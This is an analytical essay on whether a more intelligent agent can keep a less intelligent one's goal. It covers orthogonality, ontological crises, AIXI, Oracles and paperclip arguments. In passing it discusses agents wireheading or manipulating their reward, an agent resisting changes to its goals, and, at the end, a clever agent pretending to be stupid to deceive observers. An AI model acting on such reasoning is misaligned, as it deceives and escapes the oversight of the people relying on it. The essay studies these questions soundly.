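If complexity limits which goals an agent can have, the limit is probably looser for more intelligent agents, which usually have more memory and more concepts and can check a goal faster. Knowledge also makes some goals shorter to state. A chemist needs only a few words to hold the goal of keeping chlorinated solvents out of a river, while someone who knew no chemistry would first need much of a textbook. Intelligent agents can still have simple goals, since an adult can easily understand a toddler's wish to knock over a tower of bricks.

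None of this is guaranteed, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, and a skilled planner could have a small memory. More memory also helps little with arbitrary rankings. A one-terabyte disk could store an arbitrary ranking of worlds described by 37 yes-or-no facts, but not 38. A thousand such disks would raise the limit only to 47. New concepts probably add more goals that matter to anyone than extra storage does.

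Suppose that one number, c(G), measures everything that goal G requires of an agent, and that C(n) is the most that any agent of intelligence n can handle. As far as complexity is concerned, an agent of intelligence n can have G if c(G) is no greater than C(n). If C(n) rises with n, agents below a certain level of intelligence can't have a demanding goal, so orthogonality fails at those levels.

Upscalability is unaffected, because it starts from an agent that already has G. The limit C(n) is at least as high for more intelligent agents, so G can't be too complex for them. Lack of capacity would be an objection to upscalability only if C(n) fell as intelligence rose. Complexity might cause trouble in another way, for instance if complex goals bring ethical commitments with them, as the philosopher Steve Petersen argues.

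Upscalability fails when a goal uses nearly all the available resources. Suppose a goal takes 90 of a machine's 100 units of memory, and the rest of the agent takes 5 units if it is less intelligent and 20 if it is more intelligent. The machine then has room for the less intelligent agent with that goal, but not the more intelligent one. The same is true of any goal that takes more than 80 units and at most 95. Time can also be the limit. An agent that must spend 23 hours a day checking its goal has only one hour left for planning.

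This calculation assumes that the more intelligent agent needs as much space for the goal as the less intelligent one. It might free up some memory by finding a shorter description, but most rankings have none. The amount of extra memory that greater intelligence requires is also uncertain. In the comments on *the obliqueness thesis*, the post's author suggests that beyond a certain point, most gains in intelligence come from more computing power, not longer code. If so, the more intelligent agent's program might be hardly any longer, but it would still need hardware to run on, and the goal would be taking up most of the available matter.

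An agent in this position might not keep its goal for long, since it would have Bostrom's reason to discard the parts that take up a lot of storage and would rarely matter. Human goals are far smaller. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so a machine the size of a planet could set aside that much matter to store one person's goal and use almost all of its mass to work out how to achieve it.

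## What makes a goal the same goal at two levels of intelligence

A planet-sized machine would have room for one person's goal, but it would know far more than that person and think in different concepts. To say that the machine has the person's goal, we need a test for when two such different agents have the same goal. The commenter who proposed upscalability did not give one, and some tests make the thesis much easier to defend than others.

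### Three possible tests

Under the objective test, two agents have the same goal if their designers gave them the same objective or trained them with the same reward. Under the preference test, they have the same goal if they rank all outcomes in the same order and their preferences are equally strong. The behaviour test extends Armstrong's informal test for having a goal. Under this test, two agents have the same goal if both reach similar outcomes from very different starting points.

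A thermostat set to 20 degrees has the written objective of keeping its sensor's reading at 20. Suppose engineers build a far more intelligent device with the same written objective. The device might heat the room, or it might seal the sensor in a small heated box and ignore the room. The thermostat has no representation of rooms or boxes, so there is nothing for the preference test to compare. The behaviour test does not help much either, because in an ordinary house the thermostat brings both the room and the sensor to about 20 degrees from many starting temperatures. At least two very different superintelligent agents could therefore count as having the thermostat's goal.

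Nobody wrote an objective for a cow, so the objective test needs a substitute. In slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, de Font Reaulx distinguishes basic value from a mind's value function, which is its learned estimate of how much basic value to expect. Suppose that a full stomach has basic value for a cow, and that she has learned to come running when a feed bucket rattles. A far more intelligent cow with the same basic value might ignore buckets and grass and stimulate the nerves from her stomach. If she kept the learned values instead, she might want many rattling buckets. A farmer who watched where the original cow went would probably say she wanted to graze with her herd. If that was her goal, the intelligent cow should buy more pasture.

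A human can at least tell us what she prefers. If she wants to cure malaria, a far more intelligent version of her should also prefer a world without malaria, so by the preference test they have the same goal, which is a sensible answer. But if she works on malaria all her life without ending it, and the more intelligent version ends it in a year, then by the behaviour test they have different goals, because their outcomes are different. A weak chess player who nearly always loses would likewise have a different goal from a strong player who nearly always wins. Armstrong offered the behaviour test as a way to tell whether something has goals at all, and it is poorly suited to comparing agents of different ability.

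Two agents can also behave identically and have different goals. The walker in the earlier umbrella example has utilities of 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for being dry with free hands. She takes the umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 50%, and today she thinks it is 60%. A second walker has the same utilities except that he gives carrying an umbrella 8, so he takes his whenever he thinks the chance is above 20%. Today he thinks it is 30%, so he takes his too. If both then see a better forecast of 40%, she leaves her umbrella at home and he still takes his. More intelligent agents predict better, so greater intelligence can expose a difference in goals that nobody could have seen in the agents' earlier behaviour.

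The preference test is the most promising of the three, but it assumes that both agents can rank the same outcomes.

### A goal in a better model of the world

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and distinctions it uses to represent the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. The agent then replaces its classical ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its old goal has no automatic meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can make plans.

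De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. Let U be the agent's utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ be a function that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)). He also allows φ to give probabilities for several old states, in which case the value of s is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

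Choosing φ is the difficult part, and de Blanc does it by comparing predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations. A program searches for the pair of translations that minimizes the total mismatch, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

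De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and it settled on several different answers. The best one matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and the locations next to the ends with their old counterparts. It treated the new middle location as a roughly equal mix of the two old inner locations. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests it should be.

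A goal that concerns only the end of the corridor is an easy case. Suppose instead that the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The same translation gives the five new locations utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But perhaps the agent valued each step away from the left end equally, in which case the new utilities should be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The old utilities fit both versions. In both, the agent prefers to be further right, but it makes different choices under risk. With the translated utilities, it would rather have the second location for certain, worth 1, than a coin toss between the first and the third, worth 0.75. If it values each step equally, it is indifferent, because both options are worth 1.

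De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would take too much computation. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, but a more intelligent agent might well have new ones. He expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. This expectation is reasonable for two corridors of nearly equal length, but much less so for a cow's model of a field and a physicist's model of the same field.

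The method also ignores any difference that has no effect on predictions. Suppose an agent wants a gallery to hang an original painting rather than a perfect copy, but the two look and behave exactly alike in its old model. A translation that confused the original with the copy would score just as well as one that didn't, so the search would not rule it out.

### When one state becomes two

Suppose a gardening robot distinguishes only three states of a garden: in flower, in leaf and bare. It prefers them in that order. A more intelligent robot also notices whether there are bees, so each of the three states becomes two, and the old goal does not rank the two against each other.

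The new robot can rank its six states without ties in 720 ways. If it has to prefer every flowering garden to every leafy one, and every leafy garden to every bare one, it can still prefer either bees or no bees within each pair, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rankings. One robot with such a ranking might plant clover to attract bees and another might spray insecticide, but both would have kept every preference of the old robot. The number of such rankings grows quickly with the number of states. If ten states each became three, 6^10 rankings, or about 60 million, would keep the old order.

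If the new robot may also be indifferent within a pair, each pair has three options instead of two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rankings. Perhaps the most natural ranking is indifferent to bees in all three cases. De Blanc's formula gives this ranking, because both versions of a flowering garden translate into the same old state and so have the same utility. But the old robot had never considered bees, and having no view on something is different from being indifferent to it. If a woman who wants her father to stay alive learns that permanent comas exist, she will hardly conclude that she doesn't mind whether he is in one.

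Even the old ranking might change. Suppose the old robot gave a flowering garden a utility of 10 and a leafy one 5, and half of all flowering gardens have bees. The 10 might have been an average of 20 with bees and 0 without, in which case a flowering garden without bees would be worse than an average leafy one. De Blanc raises the possibility of giving an agent utilities for only some of the states in its model and having it generalise to the rest, but he doesn't say how it should do so.

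Someone could still build a more intelligent robot and install any of these rankings in it. The difficulty is saying which of the resulting robots, if any, has the old robot's goal.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* replied that a smarter agent can have a more complex conception of its goal without having a different goal from the dumber agent. This seems right in some cases. A child and a doctor may both want the child's grandmother to recover, although the doctor's idea of recovery involves scans and blood counts. The child would accept the doctor's account of what recovery is, which is a good reason to say they want the same thing. The old gardening robot isn't disposed to accept correction in this way, so nothing about it determines what a better understanding of its goal would be.

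Human values might depend on an ontology more deeply than this reply allows. In principle, an agent could start with its values and work out which states to distinguish by asking which distinctions would help it get what it values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, shows how this could work, but argues that human cognition does not meet the assumptions it requires about the origin and significance of the set of states. She concludes that, for us, the set of states is part of the basis of valuing and does not merely reflect what we value. If so, giving a person many new distinctions would change part of the basis of her values.

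People nevertheless keep many of their goals when their ontology changes. One LessWrong commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a first course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in an all-powerful, wholly good God can change a person's goals a great deal. A likely explanation is that the students can use the concept of a painting as well as before, while someone who wanted above all to please God no longer believes that God exists.

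### Rewards and facts about the world

Designers could avoid ontological crises by defining a goal over the agent's own observations, because the possible sequences of observations stay the same when the agent changes its model of what causes them. As de Blanc notes, AIXI works this way, since its reward is part of what it observes.

In the comments on Armstrong's draft, the person who objected to his use of AIXI explained why it would be hard to give AIXI a goal about the world instead. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might represent the world as particles, another as fields, and another in a way that no human would recognise. To give AIXI a goal about diamonds, a designer would have to specify what counts as a diamond in all of these programs.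 Armstrong replied that he would see what he could rescue.

Replacing the reward with a richer utility function is the obvious repair, but it can still leave an agent open to wireheading, which means tampering with its own inputs so that it sees good things. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, another LessWrong post, discusses a version whose utility function covers the whole sequence of actions and observations. The post points out that this function still takes in only what the agent can see. Such an agent could therefore score well by wireheading, like the thermostat with its sensor in a heated box.

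The commenter cited Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) as showing that the problem is not easy to fix. Dewey argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that humans do not have this goal. He proposes "value learners", which start out uncertain about which utility function is correct and treat their observations as evidence about it. This suggests that two agents could also share a goal by starting with the same candidate utility functions and the same rules of evidence. Both would be trying to find and maximise the same thing, although the more intelligent one would probably find it sooner. But Dewey's candidates are functions of the agent's actions and observations, so his proposal does not give an agent a way to find diamonds in a new ontology.

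A reward goal is the easiest kind to keep the same, because a single number arriving on a channel can mean the same thing to a simple agent and to a superintelligent one with entirely different sensors. But people who ask whether a more intelligent agent could have their goal usually mean a goal about the world. De Blanc rejects reward goals for a similar reason. A reward is only a proxy for the changes that an agent's builders care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

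*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximisers aside and takes the goals of advanced AI to be utility functions that assign value to states of affairs. It adds that a reinforcement learning agent of today's kind might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. That would limit only one design, and upscalability allows the more intelligent agent to have a different one, including a design that models itself and still wants only reward.

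### Whether intelligence simplifies goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that more intelligent agents might tend to have simpler goals. Intelligence partly consists of finding patterns, which let an agent represent the world more compactly. For example, it can remember that a picture shows a cat instead of remembering every pixel. If an agent also comes to represent its goals more compactly, those goals may become simpler as its intelligence increases.

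Ngo thinks the simplest goals are likely to apply almost everywhere and to be ones an agent can evaluate by adding up the values of many small parts. An example is the goal of having as many copies as possible of some tiny molecular pattern. Wanting as many as possible in a particular room is more complicated, because the agent then needs a definition of a room. He compares this to how some utilitarians come to see honesty and kindness as rough guides to maximising welfare, and a few go on to favour filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

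Ngo presented this as a deliberately simplified argument for the plausibility of such agents, then raised objections to it. One is that compressed knowledge is slow to use. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory could in principle forget many facts about the park's animals and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is quicker. Ngo therefore weakened his premise to say that intelligence makes representations more systematic, with simple principles at the top and details below. He expects this to affect goals too, because an agent with many conflicting goals needs some way to resolve the conflicts, and one that pursues its goals hard will keep meeting cases that its old categories don't fit.

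One reader objected that describing a goal more briefly does not make it simpler. Suppose a simple AI is choosing a number from 1 to 10 and wants 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A more intelligent AI represents this as wanting an even number. The new description is shorter, but the same five numbers satisfy it.

Ngo replied that some goals become harder to express in a better ontology. Someone who thinks the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. To represent that goal faithfully, a modern person would have to invent a different physics and explain away the photographs from space. It would be more natural to adopt a similar goal that is simple in modern terms, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. An agent with a goal about air faces the same kind of problem once it learns that air is 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. It then has to decide how far a gas can depart from these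 proportions and still be air.

Suppose an AI's goal is to choose a number from the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and a more intelligent AI compresses the list to "an even number". The two descriptions agree as long as the choice is between 1 and 10. If the new AI can later choose numbers up to 20, "an even number" permits 12 and the original list does not. "An even number no greater than 10" is also short, and it excludes 12. Both short descriptions fit every case the old AI could have met, so the new AI adds something to the goal when it chooses the shorter one. Compression can therefore change what an agent does, even if it never reverses an old preference.

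Another reader doubted that more intelligent agents generally have simpler goals. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a human's more complex than a dog's. A mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Each goal might have a shorter description in a more intelligent mind, but such a mind can also represent many goals that simpler minds cannot.

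Ngo says that a highly intelligent agent could technically keep a goal that is very complex in its new ontology. His argument therefore does not count against the weaker forms of upscalability, which require only that some more intelligent agent with the goal is possible. It bears on whether an agent could itself become more intelligent without losing its goal. On that question, he takes seriously the reply that agents would resist changes to their goals, perhaps accepting lower intelligence to do so.

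### How strict the test should be

The objective test makes upscalability nearly trivial for any agent with a written objective, since someone could copy the text into a better planner. But this establishes very little, because the better planner may act on the text in ways that nobody would recognise as pursuing the old goal.

Suppose the more intelligent agent must keep the old agent's order but may rank newly distinguished states as it likes. The thesis is still easy to satisfy, since the gardening robot has eight suitable successors even without ties. However, keeping the old order only makes a new goal compatible with the old one, not the same. If the robot that attracts bees and the robot that kills them both had the old robot's goal, they would have the same goal as each other, and they plainly do not.

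Compatibility at least holds over repeated steps, because if each new agent keeps the whole of its predecessor's order, the last agent also keeps the order of the first. Requiring only "similar outcomes" at each step doesn't guarantee this. If a series of thermostats kept rooms at 20 degrees, 20.5, 21 and so on, each room would be about as warm as the one before, but after twenty steps the room would be at 30 degrees. Anyone who argues from a human goal to a superintelligent agent by repeated steps needs a test that does not let small changes add up.

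On the strictest test, the more intelligent agent must have exactly the old agent's preferences. Such an agent might be possible, since it could keep a copy of the old agent's model and value every situation by how the old agent would have classified it. The intelligent gardening robot would then notice bees but have no preference about having them. This works fairly well for a paperclip maximiser, except in odd cases at the edge of what counts as a paperclip. It is much harder for a woman who wants her family to have good lives, because whether she would count a computer simulation of her brother as family might depend on who explained it to her and how. If so, there is no single classification for the more intelligent agent to copy. Upscalability on this test is therefore doubtful for many of the human goals that make convenient starting points.

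A defender could instead specify the outcomes for which the two agents' preferences must match exactly, and let them differ on the rest. An agent with the malaria researcher's goal would have to share her preferences about infections among people like those alive today, but could have any preferences about infections in simulated people. This version of the thesis is not trivial and may well be true. But a more intelligent agent can bring about more situations that the researcher never considered, and her preferences would not constrain it in those situations.

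## Arguments that a more intelligent agent with the same goal can exist

The malaria researcher's goal scales up if some far more intelligent agent could share her preferences about infections among people like those alive today. Nobody has built such an agent, so the arguments that one is possible rely on mathematical models and thought experiments. Most of these arguments come from defenders of orthogonality, who could not assume that any agent already had the goal. Defenders of upscalability can assume this because the researcher has it.

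### Replaceable goals

A satnav finds a fast route to any address the driver enters, and a better satnav can take the same address. If a highly intelligent planner could accept goals in this way, someone could give it the researcher's goal, which would create a more intelligent agent with that goal. This argument assumes that some planner can work with every goal of a certain kind, and that the researcher's goal is of that kind.

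AIXI is the best-known theoretical example. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, it learns by eliminating candidate programs that conflict with what has happened so far. It weights the remaining programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then uses these weights to average the future reward it expects from each plan, and follows the plan with the highest average.

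The same method works for goals other than reward. Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long, so the shorter has 80% of the weight and the longer has 20%. If the shorter one is right, the left lever produces ten paperclips and the right lever produces none. If the longer one is right, the left lever produces none and the right lever produces 30. The expected yield is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8 paperclips for the left lever and 0.2 × 30 = 6 for the right. An agent that has to pull one lever and wants paperclips will pull the left one, while an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible will pull the right one. The two agents agree about the programs, weights and expected yields, and differ only in whether they choose the higher or lower yield.

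*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how to replace AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations. "Continuous" means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. The paper proves that an optimal policy exists for every such function, but one may not exist if the function is not continuous. For example, suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, while never pressing it gives 0. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next would be better, so no policy is optimal. The lack of an optimal policy does not matter for upscalability, because an agent that presses at step 1,000 still does better than one that presses at step 10.

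A new utility function also has to assign values in cases that a reward settles automatically. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history, which one can interpret as the agent's death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always earns a reward of 1. A risky action earns 2, but half the time it ends the agent's history instead. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, because a dead agent earns nothing. But if the new goal gave death a value of 1, always taking the risky action would be worth 1⅔, since the agent would die sooner or later. A designer who gives an agent a new goal therefore has to decide how that goal values being switched off.

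Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, which is more than researchers have proved. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), AIXI is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Another agent could still do better in most of the environments we care about. AIXI also needs the real environment to be among its hypotheses, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes as a fairly weak assumption because AIXI has so many of them. Upscalability only requires AIXI to be significantly better than the agent we started with, not the best agent.

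A more serious objection is that no computer could run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure of intelligence is also uncomputable. AIXItl, a variant of AIXI, is computable because it considers only programs below a set length and running time, but its computing time roughly doubles with each bit added to the length limit. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a general family of such agents, whose designer can choose the actions, observations, rewards, planning horizon, class of programs and starting probabilities separately.

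A commenter on Armstrong's draft doubted that AIXItl or Gödel machines would be intelligent, even with unlimited resources. Gödel machines are programs that rewrite their own code once they prove that the change is an improvement. A consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a Gödel machine may be unable to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable.

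AIXI and its extensions therefore support only the logical possibility of a more intelligent agent with the same goal, and only for goals about what the agent does and observes. Arbital's page argues that there is no known reason why practical versions should exist for some goals and not for others. As of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that could reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, then size 5 takes about 4.3 billion steps and size 10 takes about 10^308. Someone who rejects orthogonality would have to believe that researchers can make this procedure practical for an agent that protects life but not for one that makes paperclips.

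The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument from unlimited agents was the only robust one for orthogonality, and that it established nothing about efficiency. That seems right. If someone built a highly intelligent agent around an explicit utility function, the argument from replaceable goals would be stronger and would support the claim that people could build the more intelligent agent. Whether real systems keep their goals apart from their planning is a separate question.

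### The ideal designer

Armstrong's argument starts with an impossible being that has goal G, unlimited intelligence and unlimited resources. Its task is to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve G. If the design has to fit in a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and the being could test them all and pick the most effective. The being does not have to exist for the argument to work. If it would succeed, there is a workable design for a highly intelligent agent with goal G, so such an agent is physically possible.

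The weak step is the inference that whatever is most effective at achieving G must be a highly intelligent agent with goal G. If G is for a bell to ring at noon every day, the best design may be a well-protected clock. Even if the job requires intelligence, the best agent for it may have a different goal. Suppose the designer wants to keep a granary full, and the local thieves can inspect the guard's programming. A guard that cared only about grain and decided case by case would let a thief escape with one sack if chasing him would mean losing two. The thieves would know this and steal one sack at a time. A guard that wanted revenge for its own sake would chase every thief, so nobody would steal. The designer would therefore build the vengeful guard, which does not share the designer's goal.

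One could instead ask the designer for the most effective design among highly intelligent agents with goal G. But the designer will fail if no such agents can exist, and the argument was supposed to show that they can.

The designer's task is much easier if an agent with G already exists. The malaria researcher is a working design with her goal, so the designer only has to improve on it, perhaps with a better memory or faster neurons. The designer can fail only if no significantly more intelligent design has her goal. She would then be very nearly the most intelligent being who could want an end to malaria, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The same would have to be true of the brightest of her colleagues who want the same thing.

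This is probably the best argument for upscalability as a claim about what is physically possible. It is less convincing for agents already near the limits of physics, or whose goals take up most of their resources, because there may be little room for improvement.

### What someone who denies orthogonality has to accept

According to Armstrong, anyone who denies orthogonality must believe that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

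- No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
- A being with goal G and arbitrarily great intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
- A human society with great resources could not achieve G, however much it wanted to.
- No alien society could do so either.
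- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce such an agent.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he says that the later ones follow from the first. If they do, the seven claims together are just as probable as the first alone. The list makes it easier to see how much the first claim rules out, but it adds no independent evidence.

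One commenter on the draft thought that the claims about human societies count against Armstrong, because a society would accept very few goals as its long-term goals. In a footnote to the published version, Armstrong suggests that a threat could give almost any society a reason to design an algorithm with goal G. A powerful and truthful being could promise the society great rewards if it succeeded and destruction if it failed, and add that nobody would ever run the algorithm. The threat does not support the claim about a society that pursues G itself, because a threatened society would want G only as a means to survival, and orthogonality is about final goals.

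Another commenter pointed out that the seven claims are hard to believe about a goal chosen at random, but that someone who denies the thesis only has to believe them about at least one goal. The commenter called this "a massive disjunction", meaning a long series of claims joined by "or", one for each goal. Suppose there are a million goals, and the seven claims have a one-in-a-million chance of being true of each, independently of the others. The chance that they are true of at least one goal is then 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. If some general fact about minds makes them true of all the goals or none, the chance could be as low as one in a million.

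The disjunction is a good objection to upscalability as originally stated, without exceptions. It barely weakens the thesis if the thesis is about "more or less any" goal, because even in the independent case we should expect only one of the million goals to fail. It also doesn't support doubts that a particular goal scales up. Someone who thinks that no agent much more intelligent than the researcher could want an end to malaria has to believe that no training, evolution or design could ever produce such an agent.

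Armstrong also allowed for exceptions. In the draft, one opposing view he considers is that there are "some goals" that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, which would be true if there were even one such goal. The published paper changes this to "large categories" of such goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes him for arguing only against a much stronger view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. This is slightly unfair, because Armstrong says his argument also works against the view about large categories, though "in a weaker fashion".

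The number of possible minds may also support orthogonality. Arbital's page says that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance for a claim of the form "some mind has property P" to be true. A commenter replied that a large number of candidates doesn't guarantee an example, since there are infinitely many integers and none has two different prime factorisations. The page also says that the argument supports the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 about as well as the existence of minds that want paperclips. If an agent with goal G already exists, having G is possible, but G might still be incompatible with high intelligence.

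### Getting paid to make paperclips

Arbital's page has a better argument for paperclip maximisers. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. We would need to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many, and the answers to these factual questions do not depend on why someone is asking. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore ask the same questions and act on the answers without being paid. Its goal would not interfere with this reasoning, whereas a belief that 2 + 2 = 5 would make it miscount its paperclips.

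The weak form of Arbital's conclusion is that an agent that pursues paperclips can exist, because making paperclips is a tractable goal. The strong form is that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself because, in Arbital's words, "the agent is as tractable as the goal." According to the strong form, if a superintelligent version of you could bring about an outcome in return for an enormous payment, an agent that wanted such outcomes for their own sake could bring it about at least as well.

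A goal's own difficulty still matters, since we could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd however much we were paid. Arbital's page also excludes goals that specify the reason for pursuing them, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

The strong form could be false. For example, an agent might be able to keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they are. A superintelligence that made paperclips for money would not need the blind spot and might plan better. The page counts this kind of handicap as evidence against orthogonality. If the handicap were counted as part of the goal's difficulty, the strong form would be true by definition.

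A commenter on the page objected that the argument is about how difficult it is to achieve different goals, not how difficult it is to have them. In the example, the people making paperclips want money, so the argument also needs the premise that an agent could do the same planning with paperclips as its final goal.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives some support for this premise. To make paperclips, an agent might need more matter, so it explores space. To do that it builds probes, to build probes it lays rails for a cart full of titanium, and to lay the rails it moves a controller upwards. Someone who wanted paperclips in order to get money would have the same chain of subgoals, with money above paperclips. Nearly all the thinking goes into problems like how to build a probe, which are much the same whether the final goal is paperclips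 or money. So it is plausible that an agent could have paperclips as its final goal, since removing the money would leave almost all of the planning unchanged.

Christiano was not convinced that every goal would be equally efficient. In the comments on Arbital's page, he suggested that a powerful agent might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and that an agent that only wanted to expand its influence could get by with less of that effort. He also suggested that an agent's goal might have to affect its behaviour in fine detail, which would make complex goals less efficient to pursue.

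Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wanted the difference to disappear as agents became more sophisticated, although he did not think a 5% loss would be a disaster. In his simple model of a race between two projects, luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two, so a project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive.

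Upscalability does not need either standard, because it does not compare agents with different goals. If having goal G uses up half of any agent's computing power, a machine with ten times the total still has ten times as much left. This overhead would limit how intelligent an agent with G could be only if it grew faster than the agent's total computing power. Suppose a machine with k units of computing power has to use k²/100 of them to keep its parts working towards G. A machine with 20 units has 16 left, and a machine with 50 has 25 left, but a machine with 80 has only 16 left. No machine could have more than 25 units left, so there would be a limit on the intelligence of agents with G. Some of the overheads that Christiano describes take up a constant fraction of the agent's resources, so they would not create such a limit.

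The payment argument therefore supports the claim that a more intelligent agent with G is physically possible, as long as some sufficiently intelligent agent is physically possible and could work for pay, and someone could specify when to pay it. Specifying this is straightforward when the goal concerns malaria infections among people like those alive today. When the goal is that of a woman who wants her family to have good lives, whoever writes the contract would have to decide cases that her own preferences may leave open.

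### Consulting an oracle

Armstrong uses "Oracle" to mean a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a particular action. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and chooses the one that best achieves G. Armstrong concludes that the combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G, so if orthogonality is false, Oracles must be impossible to build.

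For upscalability, the existing agent can take the place of the human-level AI. The malaria researcher could think of 20 ways to spend next year's budget, ask how many infections each would lead to, and choose the one with the fewest. Since she already has the goal, nobody needs to write it down or translate it into a new ontology. The combined system acts on her preferences as they are, including any that depend on how someone describes a situation to her.

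The construction requires a predictor that works for any goal. Armstrong argues that any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them. A critic would have to believe that only agents with certain goals can do this, and that they would lose the ability if their goals changed. A forecast of malaria cases is equally accurate whether the reader wants to reduce them or increase them, so it is hard to believe that the predictions themselves depend on the goal. It is less clear that a predictor could become so good without goals of its own, because, as Arbital's page points out, an efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on.

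The judge also has to understand the predictions. The researcher can compare numbers of infections, but a cow cannot use a written forecast, so the construction does not obviously apply to the cow's goals. Even a judge who understands the predictions might be misled about some of them.

The researcher may also be too slow to judge every option. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions. If she read one forecast a minute for eight hours a day, she would need about 57,000 years to read a forecast for each version. She could instead ask the predictor which version she would choose if she had read all ten billion forecasts. This is a factual question about her, so a sufficiently general predictor could answer it, and the answer would still depend on her preferences.

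Finally, the argument works only if the researcher and the Oracle count as one agent. A critic could say that having an Oracle does not make the researcher more intelligent, just as owning an encyclopaedia does not. Armstrong cares about whether a system can achieve its goals in many situations, whatever happens inside it, and he is willing to treat committees and corporations as agents if they act like agents. By that standard, the researcher and the Oracle together are a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to reduce malaria. Someone who thinks that an agent's intelligence and goal must belong to a single mind will not accept this.

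If people could build a general predictor, the construction would support the claim that they could build a more intelligent agent with the researcher's goal, not just that such an agent is physically possible. It does not establish that she could become that agent herself, because her own intelligence stays the same and so her goal is never tested against a change in how she thinks.

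## Goals that might not survive greater intelligence

If the malaria researcher became far more intelligent, she might stop caring about malaria. That alone would not refute the weaker forms of upscalability, because another equally intelligent agent could still want to end the disease. To refute them, a critic must find a goal that no significantly more intelligent agent could have, however that agent came to exist. Critics of orthogonality have suggested several candidates, some of which depend on disputed claims about morality.

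### Goals about one's own intelligence

Suppose a man of average intelligence wants above all to be stupid. A highly intelligent agent could have the same goal if an engineer had just built it that way. Bostrom says such an agent might not stay intelligent for long. But if the engineer had locked its hardware to prevent it from tampering with itself, it could keep both its intelligence and its goal for years. A more intelligent agent with this goal is therefore possible, although the man himself would have every reason not to become one.

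The goal of impressing people who want you to be an idiot is less of a problem for the upscalability thesis than it looks, because a clever agent could pretend to be stupid. It would have to become stupid only if its audience could tell the difference.

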